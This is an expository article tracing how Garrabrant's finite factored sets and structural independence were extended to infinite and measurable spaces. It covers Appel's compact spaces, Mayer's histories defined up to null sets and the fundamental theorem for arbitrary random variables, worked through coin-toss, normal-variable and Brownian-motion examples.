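The first example is the variable that records whether there are finitely many heads. Changing finitely many tosses does not affect it, so we can drop any finite number of tosses and still determine the variable from the rest. Since any toss can be dropped, the intersection of all the determining sets is empty, and the empty set does not determine the variable. The variable therefore has no smallest determining set, so it has no history in the original sense.

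In the second example, X records whether the outcome is the empty set (all tails) and Y whether it is the set of all natural numbers (all heads). Each depends on every toss, and both events cannot happen together, so a structural definition should presumably class X and Y as dependent. However, if toss n is heads with probability pₙ, then

P(all tails) = ∏ₙ (1 − pₙ) and P(all heads) = ∏ₙ pₙ.

All tails can have positive probability only if pₙ tends to 0, and all heads only if pₙ tends to 1. For instance, if pₙ = 1/2ⁿ, all tails has probability about 0.29 and all heads has probability 0. At least one of the two events therefore has probability zero in every factorizing distribution. An event of probability zero is independent of every event, so X and Y are always independent, even though their histories overlap completely.

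This is a failure of completeness that appears only in the limit. With ten fair coins, the product of the two probabilities is about one in a million while the joint probability is 0, so the events are still slightly dependent. Because of this example, Garrabrant did not expect the fundamental theorem to hold for infinitely many factors, but conjectured that it would hold for finitely many factors with infinitely many values each.

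### Three candidate definitions

Garrabrant listed three ways to define structural independence when there may be no smallest generating set:

1. **Disjoint generating sets.** X and Y are independent if some set of factors that generates X is disjoint from some set that generates Y. One then defines time from independence.
2. **Intersection.** The history of X is the intersection of all the sets that generate X, whether or not the intersection itself generates X. The other definitions stay as they were.
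3. **Finite grouping.** We merge the factors into finitely many groups and treat each group as one factor. X and Y are independent given Z if some such grouping gives them disjoint histories for every value of Z.

The first and third differ mainly when Z has infinitely many values. Suppose a whole number N is a further factor, X is the first N tosses, and Y is the next toss. At each value of N, the histories of X and Y are disjoint. But a single grouping that worked for every N would have to put each toss in its own group, so there would be infinitely many groups.

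The table shows the results of applying the definitions to all three examples. The last row gives the probabilistic result, which is "independent" if the variables are independent under every factorizing distribution.

| Definition | "Finitely many heads" and itself | "All tails" and "all heads" | First N tosses and the next, given N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint generating sets | Dependent | Dependent | Independent |
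| Intersection | Independent | Dependent | Independent |
| Finite grouping | Dependent | Dependent | Dependent |
| Probability | Independent | Independent | Independent |

The second definition makes "finitely many heads" independent of itself, which looks absurd for a variable with two possible values. Garrabrant suggested that this might be desirable. By Kolmogorov's zero–one law, an event that no finite number of independent tosses can affect has probability 0 or 1, so the variable is constant with probability 1.

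Garrabrant was nevertheless most optimistic about the third definition, conjecturing that it alone could satisfy composition together with the four semigraphoid axioms. It is also the only one that differs from probability in all three columns. None of the definitions matches probability for "all tails" and "all heads", so any theorem that covers infinitely many factors has to exclude such variables or define histories differently.

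### Appel's compact spaces

Appel's *Countably Factored Spaces* uses Garrabrant's second definition but allows only variables that fit the geometry of the space, which must be a compact metric space. The set of infinite coin-toss sequences is one example, if two sequences count as close when they agree on a long initial run of tosses.

A partition is permissible if, when we shrink each part to a single point, any two of these points have neighborhoods that do not overlap. Every part is therefore *closed*, meaning that it contains the limit of any convergent sequence of its own points. The set of coin-flip sequences with finitely many heads is not closed. It contains every sequence of n heads followed by tails forever, but as n grows, these converge to the sequence of all heads, which is not in the set. Events we condition on must also be closed.

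Suppose J₁, J₂, J₃ and so on all generate X, and each contains the next. Their intersection also generates X because the parts of X are closed. To see this, take two outcomes s and t in the conditioning event, and for each n form the hybrid that agrees with s on Jₙ and with t elsewhere. Each hybrid is in the same part of X as s. Each coordinate changes at most once along the sequence, so the hybrids converge to the one that agrees with s on the intersection of all the Jₙ and with t elsewhere. Since the part is closed, it contains this limit, so the intersection generates X.

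A compact metric space can have only countably many factors with more than one value. We can therefore replace any intersection of generating sets with an intersection of countably many of them, and then with a shrinking sequence like the one above. This gives a smallest generating set, which is the history. Appel also proved that the history of a joint variable is still the union of the separate histories, even for infinitely many variables, and that the semigraphoid axioms hold.

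The restriction also excludes Garrabrant's other example. Sequences with a single head converge to all tails as the head moves later, so "not all tails" is not closed. The only permissible yes-or-no variables on coin sequences are those that depend on finitely many tosses. For a temperature between 0 and 100 degrees, the only permissible ones are constants. For example, "Is it above 20 degrees?" is not permissible, because temperatures above 20 can converge to 20, which is not above 20. This seems to me a serious drawback, since thresholds are among the most common variables in practice.

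Appel proved soundness in the form

P(A ∩ C) · P(B ∩ C) = P(A ∩ B ∩ C) · P(C),

where A is an event about X, B is an event about Y and C is a single value of Z. If Z is continuous, C usually has probability zero, and the equation reduces to 0 = 0. Appel wanted a stronger version about conditional probabilities but had not proved one.

Around the same time, Daniel Filan independently extended all of Garrabrant's results, including completeness, to countable sample spaces. The forum user TurnTrout contributed several essential parts of the proof. A countable space can have only finitely many non-trivial factors, so the characteristic polynomials become manageable power series in finitely many kinds of factor. However, a countable space cannot include a continuous quantity.

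### Conditioning on events of probability zero

Mayer started from measure theory, the standard foundation of probability on infinite spaces. In measure theory, a probability distribution assigns probabilities only to the events in a chosen collection, called a *σ-algebra*. The collection contains the whole space, the complement of each of its events and the union of any countable list of them. The usual σ-algebra for real numbers contains every interval and every set that can be built from intervals in these ways, so "above 20 degrees" is an event.

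A *null set* is an event of probability zero, and something holds *almost surely* if it holds outside a null set. If a number is drawn uniformly from an interval, each single point of the interval is a null set, although together the points make up the whole interval.

When Z = z has probability zero, we cannot divide by P(Z = z), so we usually define P(A | Z) as a function of Z whose integral over any event about Z equals the joint probability of that event and A. This determines the function only up to null sets, so we could change its value at any single z of probability zero and still meet the definition. For the same reason, the history of a variable given one particular value of Z is no longer meaningful by itself.

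According to *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets*, none of this matters when there is no conditioning, and Mayer's thesis had extended the case without conditioning to arbitrary measure spaces.

### A product shape without independence

In October 2023, Mayer showed that the obvious conditional definition for infinite spaces fails even with two factors. That definition keeps the product condition from finite spaces and requires every event Z = z to be a product.

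Two factors x and y each take a value in [0, 1] or [2, 3], so an outcome (x, y) is a point in one of four unit squares. A variable Z gives the position within the square but not which square it is. Given Z = (a, b), x is a or a + 2, and y is b or b + 2. If the point is uniformly distributed over the squares, these four combinations are equally likely, so x and y are independent given Z.

Mayer's counterexample changes where the upper values are. Given Z = (a, b), x is now either a or 2 + f(a, b), and y is either b or 2 + g(a, b), where

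f(a, b) = ab + (1 − b)a² and g(a, b) = ab + (1 − a)b².

All four combinations are still possible, so each event Z = (a, b) consists of the corners of a rectangle and is a product. For example, at a = b = 0.5, both f and g are 0.375, and the corners are (0.5, 0.5), (2.375, 0.5), (0.5, 2.375) and (2.375, 2.375).

To find the conditional probabilities, we condition on Z being in a tiny disc around (a, b) and let the disc shrink. The outcomes that fit form four small patches, one around each corner. Under the uniform distribution, the probability of a corner is proportional to the area of its patch. Calculus gives these areas relative to the patch at the lower-left corner:

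- **Both values low:** 1
- **Only x high:** ∂f/∂a
- **Only y high:** ∂g/∂b
- **Both high:** (∂f/∂a)(∂g/∂b) − (∂f/∂b)(∂g/∂a)

Independence requires the first area times the last to equal the product of the other two. The subtracted term prevents this. At a = b = 0.5, ∂f/∂a and ∂g/∂b are both 1, while ∂f/∂b and ∂g/∂a are both 1/4. The last area is therefore 15/16, and the others are 1. (Mayer's own calculation transposes two derivatives and so gets different numbers, but the conclusion is the same.)

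| | y = 0.5 | y = 2.375 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0.5 | 16/63 | 16/63 |
| x = 2.375 | 16/63 | 15/63 |

x is high with probability 1/2 if y is low and 15/31 (about 0.48) if y is high. The dependence is small, but the subtracted term is positive everywhere inside the square, so x and y are dependent given almost every value of Z.

In a finite space, the probability of each corner is the probability of its x-value times that of its y-value, so independence follows from the shape. In a continuous space, the probabilities also depend on how much Z stretches or compresses area near each corner, which the list of corners doesn't show. If f depended only on a, or g only on b, the subtracted term would be zero and x and y would be independent.

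This also rules out the stronger soundness theorem that Appel wanted. The four squares form a compact metric space and Z is continuous, so the partition by Z is permissible. x and y are orthogonal given Z by Appel's definition, but dependent under the conditional probabilities. Mayer's 2024 paper includes a related counterexample, which again shows that the finite product condition no longer characterizes disintegration.

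### A history up to null sets

Mayer replaced the product condition with the property it was meant to guarantee. A set J of factors disintegrates Z if, under every factorizing distribution, its background variables are independent of all the others given Z. The background variables in J and Z must also together determine X. Since different values of Z may require different factors, J is a *random index set*, which can vary between outcomes but depends only on the value of Z.

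This definition still does not guarantee a smallest J. In the example with four squares, choose one value z₀ of Z, and let J be {x} when Z = z₀ and {x, y} otherwise. This J generates x given Z:

- Wherever J is {x, y}, no factors are left over, so there is nothing to check.
- If Z = z₀ has probability zero, what happens there doesn't affect independence given Z.
- If Z = z₀ has positive probability, conditioning on it is the same as in a finite space. The event is a product of two pairs of values, so x and y are independent given it.

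The same construction works for every choice of z₀. A smallest generating set would have to lie inside all of these sets, so it could not contain y. But {x} does not generate x given Z, because x and y are dependent. Each exception is harmless by itself, but there are uncountably many, and together they cover the whole space.

A few days later, Mayer published a definition that avoids this problem by choosing the null sets in advance. For each factor, we fix which events have probability zero, and consider only factorizing distributions with exactly those null sets. On the real line, for instance, a family can include all normal distributions with positive variance, but then excludes the uniform distribution on [0, 1], which gives probability zero to everything above 1. Two random index sets count as the same if they differ only on a null set.

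If single points are null sets in the four squares, all the exceptional versions of J above are almost surely equal to {x, y}. Then x and y both have the history {x, y} given Z, and this overlap agrees with the dependence.

The general proof resembles Appel's in outline. Mayer shows that the intersection of two generating sets generates X, and then that the intersection of a countable list does. There may be uncountably many generating sets, so Mayer then reduces them to a countable list. For each factor, we build up the union of the regions where the various generating sets leave that factor out, adding one region at a time. At every step, we choose a region that adds nearly as much new probability as any other would. If some region still had a part of positive probability p outside the union, every step would have added nearly p or more, and the total would exceed 1. The countably many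 chosen regions therefore cover every other region up to a null set. Taking the corresponding generating sets for each of the finitely many factors gives a countable list, whose intersection is the history.

### The theorem for finitely many factors

On 12 November 2023, Mayer announced the fundamental theorem for these histories. With finitely many factors, X and Y have almost surely disjoint histories given Z exactly when they are independent given Z under every factorizing distribution with the chosen null sets. The factors can be any measurable spaces (sets with a σ-algebra) with null sets chosen in this way. The theorem requires no notion of distance, and whether the temperature is above 20 degrees counts as an ordinary variable.

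Garrabrant had conjectured a theorem of this kind for finitely many factors, though with histories defined by product shape. Mayer's proof, like the finite one, identifies a history with the relevant factors, but for almost all values of Z at once instead of one event at a time.

The theorem is not circular, even though defining histories through probability puts independence on both sides, because the two conditions differ. The definition concerns whether J is independent of *all* the remaining factors, and Mayer found that it is enough to check this under a single factorizing distribution.

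The four squares show why. Changing to another distribution with the same null sets multiplies the weight of each corner by a number for its x-value and a number for its y-value. To test for independence, we compare the product of the weights at two opposite corners with the product at the other two. Each pair of opposite corners includes each x-value and each y-value once, so the change multiplies both products by the same factor. The products are therefore equal after the change exactly when they were equal before.

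The theorem reduces a question about all factorizing distributions to calculations under one of them. This reduction does not work for arbitrary X and Y, as the accidental independence of a fair coin and the match variable showed.

Mayer expected that one could go further and find a criterion that does not mention probabilities, as in the finite case. Mayer also hoped that, since infinite spaces are in some sense limits of finite ones, more and more data should let us refine our view of which variables are structurally independent. Mayer had proved neither by November 2023. Mayer was also fairly confident that the conversion of causal graphs would carry over to graphs whose nodes take values in measurable spaces. A reader commented that the announcement should include a concrete problem that the new theorem solves and the finite one does not.

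### Why infinite histories remained out of reach

The proof that a history exists requires one fixed system of null sets. The null sets of the separate factors determine those of the whole space when there are finitely many factors, but not when there are infinitely many.

In an infinite sequence of independent coin tosses, changing the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.51 on every toss leaves the null sets of each single toss unchanged, because heads and tails are both still possible. But the long-run share of heads is almost surely 0.5 for the fair sequence and 0.51 for the biased one, so the event "the share tends to 0.5" has probability 1 under the first distribution and 0 under the second. If we kept only distributions with the same null sets as the fair sequence, we would exclude even this slight change of bias. If we keep both distributions, "almost surely" no longer has a single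 meaning, and we cannot reduce the uncountable intersection to a countable one in the same way.

Mayer noted that the easiest solution is to allow infinitely many factors but only variables with finite histories. Any three such variables together depend on finitely many factors, so the November theorem applies directly. This is enough for many processes that have a beginning. For example, if somebody takes one step left or right after each coin toss, their position after 1,000 tosses depends on only 1,000 factors.

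Whether they *ever* return to the starting point has an infinite history, so it would not be a variable. Neither would the long-run share of heads or Garrabrant's "all tails". The restriction also excludes processes without a beginning if each state depends on fresh randomness from every earlier step. Mayer compared the permitted cases to an infinite directed graph with paths from a start node to every other node.

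Continuous time would also be impossible. If the state at each moment contains some randomness that earlier states lack, its history strictly contains theirs. A history with n factors can contain at most n smaller histories nested inside one another, so only finitely many moments could come before any given one.

Countably many factors are enough to avoid this if histories can be infinite. For example, we can label the factors with the rational numbers and let the state at time t consist of all the factors with labels below t. Then between any two moments there is a third whose history is strictly between theirs. A commenter on *Countably Factored Spaces* saw the possibility of something like continuous time as an advantage of Appel's approach. In 2023, Appel's theory allowed infinite histories but had no completeness theorem, while Mayer's had the full theorem but only for finite histories.

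## Structural independence for arbitrary random variables

*A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2024) removed the restriction to finite histories and no longer required the sample space to be a product. The theory starts from a family of random variables Uᵢ, one for each label i in a set I, where I can be any set, even an uncountable one. Each Uᵢ can take values in any measurable space, so its value may be a number, a picture or a day's record of temperatures. The Uᵢ serve as background variables, so we can still call them factors. The only assumption is that they are independent. The question is which independences among any measurable functions X, Y and Z of the family follow from that assumption alone.

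### The reference distribution

Mayer fixes a distribution ℙ under which the factors are independent. Mayer then considers every distribution P that also makes them independent and is *absolutely continuous* with respect to ℙ, meaning that every null set of ℙ is also a null set of P. X and Y are structurally independent given Z if they are independent given Z under all of these distributions.

P may have null sets that ℙ does not. For example, a factor that is normally distributed under ℙ can be uniform between 0 and 1 under P. The 2023 theory required P and ℙ to have the same null sets, but relaxing this requirement does not affect which independences are structural. Mixing a little of ℙ into each factor of P gives a distribution that has the same null sets as ℙ and is as close to P as we like, and conditional independence is preserved in the limit.

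The choice of reference affects the result. Suppose the two factors are today's rainfall in two distant towns, and X indicates whether the amounts are exactly equal. If each town has a 60% chance of staying dry, both are dry with probability 0.36, and the history of X contains both factors. If the factors are instead the towns' exact temperatures, with continuous distributions, they are equal with probability zero, so X is almost surely constant and its history is empty.

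Without a reference, we would have to allow both distributions that make equal temperatures possible and distributions that don't, and "almost surely" would have no fixed meaning. Some variables would then have no smallest generating set, as in the example with four squares.

With infinitely many factors, absolute continuity also limits how far P can move away from ℙ. Kakutani's theorem on infinite products, which Mayer covers in an appendix, gives the exact limit. For a factor with countably many values, the *affinity* of its distributions under P and ℙ is

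ρᵢ = Σᵤ √(P(Uᵢ = u) · ℙ(Uᵢ = u)),

and an integral replaces the sum for continuous factors. The affinity is 1 if the two distributions are the same and less than 1 otherwise. Suppose each factor's distribution under P is absolutely continuous with respect to its distribution under ℙ. Then P is absolutely continuous with respect to ℙ exactly when the product of all the affinities is greater than zero. If the product is zero, some event has probability 1 under P and 0 under ℙ.

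For an infinite sequence of fair coin tosses, changing the probability of heads to 0.51 on one toss gives an affinity of about 0.99995. After 10,000 such changes the product of the affinities is about 0.61. If we change every toss, the product tends to zero, so the theory excludes that change. In general, if toss n shows heads with probability pₙ, the sum of (pₙ − ½)² must be finite. We can therefore change any finite number of tosses as much as we like, but changes to infinitely many tosses must shrink quickly enough. For example, pₙ = 0.5 + 0.4/n satisfies this condition, but pₙ = 0.5 + 0.4/√n does not.

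This matters for the person who takes one step left or right after each toss. If the coins are fair, they almost surely return to the starting point, so the variable for whether they return is constant and has an empty history. If the reference probability of stepping right is 0.6 on every toss, they return with probability 0.8, and the variable's history contains every toss.

### Sets of factors that depend on Z

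The theory keeps the random index sets from 2023. A random index set J is a set of factors that can vary with Z. Formally, "factor i is in J" must be an event for every i. J can depend only on Z, because otherwise learning which factors are in J could reveal something that Z does not.

Let U₁, U₂ and U₃ be independent standard normal variables. Define X and Y by

- X = U₂ and Y = U₃ if U₁ > 0,
- X = U₃ and Y = U₂ otherwise.

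U₁ determines whether X copies factor 2 or factor 3. Let J be {2} when U₁ > 0 and {3} otherwise. Given U₁, the factor in J is independent of the other factors and determines X. We cannot leave this factor out on any event of positive probability, because X still varies once U₁ is known. J is therefore the history of X given U₁. The history of Y given U₁ is {3} when U₁ > 0 and {2} otherwise, so the two histories are disjoint everywhere.

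| What we know | History of X | History of Y | Structurally independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} | No |
| The size of U₁ but not its sign | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} | No |
| U₁, and it is positive | {2} | {3} | Yes |
| U₁, and it is not positive | {3} | {2} | Yes |

No fixed set of factors could give this result. The smallest fixed set that determines X for every value of U₁ is {2, 3}, and the same is true of Y, so the two sets would overlap.

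X and Y are also independent without conditioning on U₁, because swapping two independent standard normals leaves their joint distribution unchanged. But this independence depends on U₂ and U₃ having the same distribution. If we raise the mean of U₂ to 1, the covariance of X and Y becomes −¼. Given U₁, X and Y stay independent however we change the distributions of the three factors.

### Checking disintegration under one distribution

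Mayer again defines disintegration through independence instead of product shape. Let U_J denote the factors in J together with their values, and let J′ be the set of all other factors. J *disintegrates* Z if U_J and U_J′ are independent given Z. J *generates* X given Z if, in addition, U_J and Z together almost surely determine X.

As in 2023, one distribution is enough to check this, now even with infinitely many factors. Suppose U_J and U_J′ are independent given Z under ℙ, and we switch to another distribution P in the family. If P differs from ℙ in finitely many factors, the switch multiplies the weight of each outcome by one number for each changed factor. Let f be the product of these numbers over the factors in J, and g the product over the rest. For an event A about U_J and an event B about U_J′,

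P(A ∩ B | Z) = E[1_A · f · 1_B · g | Z] / E[f · g | Z],

where E is the average under ℙ, and 1_A is 1 if A happens and 0 otherwise. Since U_J and U_J′ are independent given Z under ℙ, the right-hand side splits into

(E[1_A · f | Z] / E[f | Z]) · (E[1_B · g | Z] / E[g | Z]).

The first bracket is P(A | Z) and the second is P(B | Z), so U_J and U_J′ are still independent given Z under P.

If P differs from ℙ in infinitely many factors, we can change them a few at a time and take the limit, which exists because P is absolutely continuous with respect to ℙ. For the coins with pₙ = 0.5 + 0.4/√n, the multipliers for the first n tosses tend to zero almost surely under ℙ, so their limit cannot be used as a weight.

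### The smallest generating set

Suppose J and K both generate X given Z. They divide the factors into four groups: those in both sets, those only in J, those only in K, and those in neither. Because J and K both disintegrate Z, the four groups are independent of one another given Z.

Now suppose we know Z and the factors in both J and K. X is then a function of the factors in J but not K, and also of the factors in K but not J. These two groups are independent, so X is independent of itself and has no randomness left. The factors in both sets therefore determine X given Z, and the intersection of J and K generates X. In the finite theory, the corresponding proof had to construct hybrid outcomes.

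A similar argument covers a shrinking sequence of sets J₁, J₂, J₃, … that all generate X. Let J be their intersection. Given Z and U_J, X is independent of the factors outside each Jₙ, and hence of all the factors outside J. But Z, U_J and the factors outside J together determine X, so Z and U_J alone must determine it.

This also settles Garrabrant's example, the variable for whether an infinite sequence of coin flips has finitely many heads. The empty set generates this variable, as it should, because the variable is almost surely constant.

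Sequences are not enough when there are uncountably many generating sets and uncountably many factors, so Mayer uses Zorn's lemma. The lemma guarantees a minimal generating set if every chain of generating sets (a collection in which any two members are ordered by inclusion) has a lower bound that also generates X. An ordinary intersection may not provide this bound, because uncountably many exceptions, each harmless on its own, can add up, as they did in the four squares. The *almost-sure intersection* handles each factor separately, containing factor i on the largest event on which, up to null sets, every member of the chain contains i.

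A minimal generating set is also the smallest. Its intersection with any other generating set also generates X and, by minimality, cannot be smaller than the minimal set, so every generating set contains the minimal one. The smallest generating set is the history of X given Z, written H(X | Z). Any two smallest generating sets contain each other almost surely, so the history is unique up to null sets.

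With uncountably many factors, we have to make such comparisons one factor at a time. Suppose the factors are labelled with the numbers from 0 to 1, Z is uniform on the same interval, and J contains only the factor whose label is Z. J is never empty, but each factor has probability zero of being in J, so J is equivalent to the empty set for every conditional probability.

### Irrelevance and the fundamental theorem

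Factor i is *irrelevant* to X given Z if changing the distribution of that factor alone never changes the distribution of X given Z. A factor may be irrelevant for some values of Z and relevant for others, so the irrelevant factors, like the history, form a random index set. In the example with three normals, U₃ is irrelevant to X given U₁ wherever U₁ > 0. The history of X given Z is the complement of the largest irrelevant set.

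Changing the distribution of factor i multiplies the weights by a function of Uᵢ. If no such change affects the distribution of X given Z, then X and Uᵢ are independent given Z. A factor is therefore irrelevant exactly when it is structurally independent of X given each value of Z.

Mayer's fundamental theorem states that X and Y are structurally independent given Z if and only if

H(X | Z) ∩ H(Y | Z) = ∅

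almost surely. One direction follows from the definitions. If the histories are disjoint, X depends only on Z and the factors in H(X | Z), while Y depends only on Z and the factors outside it. These two groups are independent given Z under every distribution in the family.

For the converse, the mutual exclusion argument from the finite proof still shows that a factor cannot be relevant to both X and Y, now at almost every value of Z. The finite proof then puts nearly all the probability on a single outcome, which is impossible if single outcomes have to be null sets. Reweighting the factors provides a way around this:

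1. Let R be the random set of factors relevant to X given Z, and N the set of all the others. Changing the factors in N does not affect X given Z, so X and U_N are independent given Z, under every distribution in the family.
2. By mutual exclusion, the factors in R are irrelevant to U_N. U_R and U_N are therefore independent given Z, and R disintegrates Z.
3. The independence in step 1 survives every reweighting of the factors in R. This is possible only if X and U_R *together* are independent of U_N given Z.
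4. Once Z and U_R are known, X is therefore independent of U_N. But Z, U_R and U_N determine X, so Z and U_R must already do so.

R therefore generates X given Z, so it contains the history of X given Z. The same argument applies to Y. Since no factor is relevant to both X and Y, their histories given Z are disjoint.

The theorem covers the events "all tails" and "all heads" in an infinite sequence of coin flips, the example that made Garrabrant doubt such an extension. With a reference distribution, at least one of these events is a null set and has an empty history, so the two events are structurally independent under the theorem, which is not the result Garrabrant wanted.

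### What determines the history

In his November 2023 post *The Fundamental Theorem for measurable factor spaces*, Mayer justified the definition of structural independence by two requirements. It should guarantee ordinary independence under every product distribution, and it should be the strongest notion that does so. These requirements determine which variables are structurally independent, but they do not determine the history.

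For example, given that two coins match, each has the history {1, 2}. If we instead assigned {1} to every variable that still varies and the empty set to every constant, we would correctly identify which variables have disjoint histories. But {1} does not disintegrate the event that the coins match, because the coins are dependent given that event.

Requiring the assigned sets to generate their variables removes this freedom. Each assigned set must then contain the true history. Suppose X's set also contains an extra factor i that can still vary given Z. Uᵢ is structurally independent of X, but Uᵢ's set must contain i too, so the two sets overlap and wrongly indicate dependence. The only possible extra factors are therefore those whose values Z determines, and choosing the smallest set removes them.

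### The sum and difference of two normals

Let U₁ and U₂ be independent standard normals, and let S = U₁ + U₂ and D = U₁ − U₂. The covariance of S and D is Var(U₁) − Var(U₂) = 0. Since S and D are jointly normal, zero covariance implies that they are independent.

Both factors are needed to determine S, and both are needed to determine D. Without conditioning, their histories are both {1, 2}, so the independence is not structural. There must then be a distribution in the family that breaks it, and many do:

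- If U₁ has variance 2 and U₂ has variance 1, the correlation between S and D is ⅓.
- If both factors are uniform between 0 and 1, S and D are uncorrelated but dependent. The size of D exceeds 0.5 with probability ¼, but never when S is above 1.5.

By the Kac–Bernstein theorem, the sum and difference of two independent variables are independent only if both variables are normal with the same variance. The exceptions within the family therefore have only three parameters, the two means and the shared variance, while the family as a whole allows any two densities.

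The exceptions can be hard to recognize in data. If the variances are 1.1 and 1, the correlation between S and D is about 0.05, and detecting it at two standard errors takes roughly 1,800 pairs of measurements.

The result also depends on which independent family we start from. S and D are independent under ℙ, and together they determine U₁ and U₂. We could therefore take S and D as the factors instead, in which case they are structurally independent and U₁ and U₂ are not. The distribution of the two normals gives no reason to prefer either pair, or a pair obtained by any other rotation of the axes.

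### Histories with infinitely many factors

In the finite theory, a variable that is structurally independent of Y and of W is also structurally independent of the pair (Y, W). For arbitrary random variables, the same holds for infinite sequences, because the history of a sequence is the union of the histories of its members. So to show that X is structurally independent of a continuous path, it is enough to show that X is structurally independent of the position at each rational time, since these positions determine the path.

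Infinite histories also allow processes in continuous time, but for some of these processes the theory does not capture all the independence. *Brownian motion* is a continuous random path whose movements over separate stretches of time are independent, and physicists use it to model a particle jostled by molecules. No family of factors makes its past and future movements structurally independent at every moment.

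Suppose there were such a family. For any given moment, each factor that affects the path would affect either the movements before that moment or those after it, but never both. As we move the dividing moment forward, the factor would switch from affecting the later movements to affecting the earlier ones at a single instant, so it could affect only movements arbitrarily close to that instant. But any event that depends only on arbitrarily short stretches of a Brownian path around one instant has probability 0 or 1, so the factor could not affect the path at all.

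We can still build Brownian motion from a countable family of independent normal variables. One standard method starts at 0, draws the position at time 1, then the deviation at time ½ from the straight line between the two endpoints, then the deviations at times ¼ and ¾, and so on. The history of the position at time 1 contains only the first variable, and the history of the position at time ½ contains the first two. The position at time 1 is therefore strictly before the position at time ½ in structural time.

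### Further work

Besides causal discovery, Mayer's list of further work includes an item on constraints, which points to *Qualitative Mechanism Independence* (2025) by Richardson, Peters and Halpern. They thank Mayer for catching problems in the presentation.

Richardson, Peters and Halpern represent a system by mechanisms, each with a set of source variables and a set of target variables. A distribution fits if we can give each mechanism its own independent noise variable, so that its sources and noise determine its targets. Suppose one mechanism produces X, and two others each produce Y from X. Given X, Y is then a function of each of two independent noise variables, so it must be constant, which makes Y a function of X. The intersection of two generating sets is also a generating set for the same reason. Mechanisms may also form loops, in which case the noise need not determine the other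 variables. Mayer's theory requires X, Y and Z to be functions of the independent family, so it does not directly apply to those cases.

*Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026) appears to have approached a related question independently. It argues that d-separation is a rule about paths that does not explain how a system produces its independences, and it interprets d-separation in terms of functional dependencies before adding any probabilities. The result explains the existing test for graphs and is not meant as a new algorithm. Mayer's theorem is more general in one respect, because it also covers variables that are not nodes of any graph.

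There is little sign yet of progress on causal discovery itself. As of August 2026, Mayer's LessWrong page listed no posts after the July 2025 announcement of the paper.
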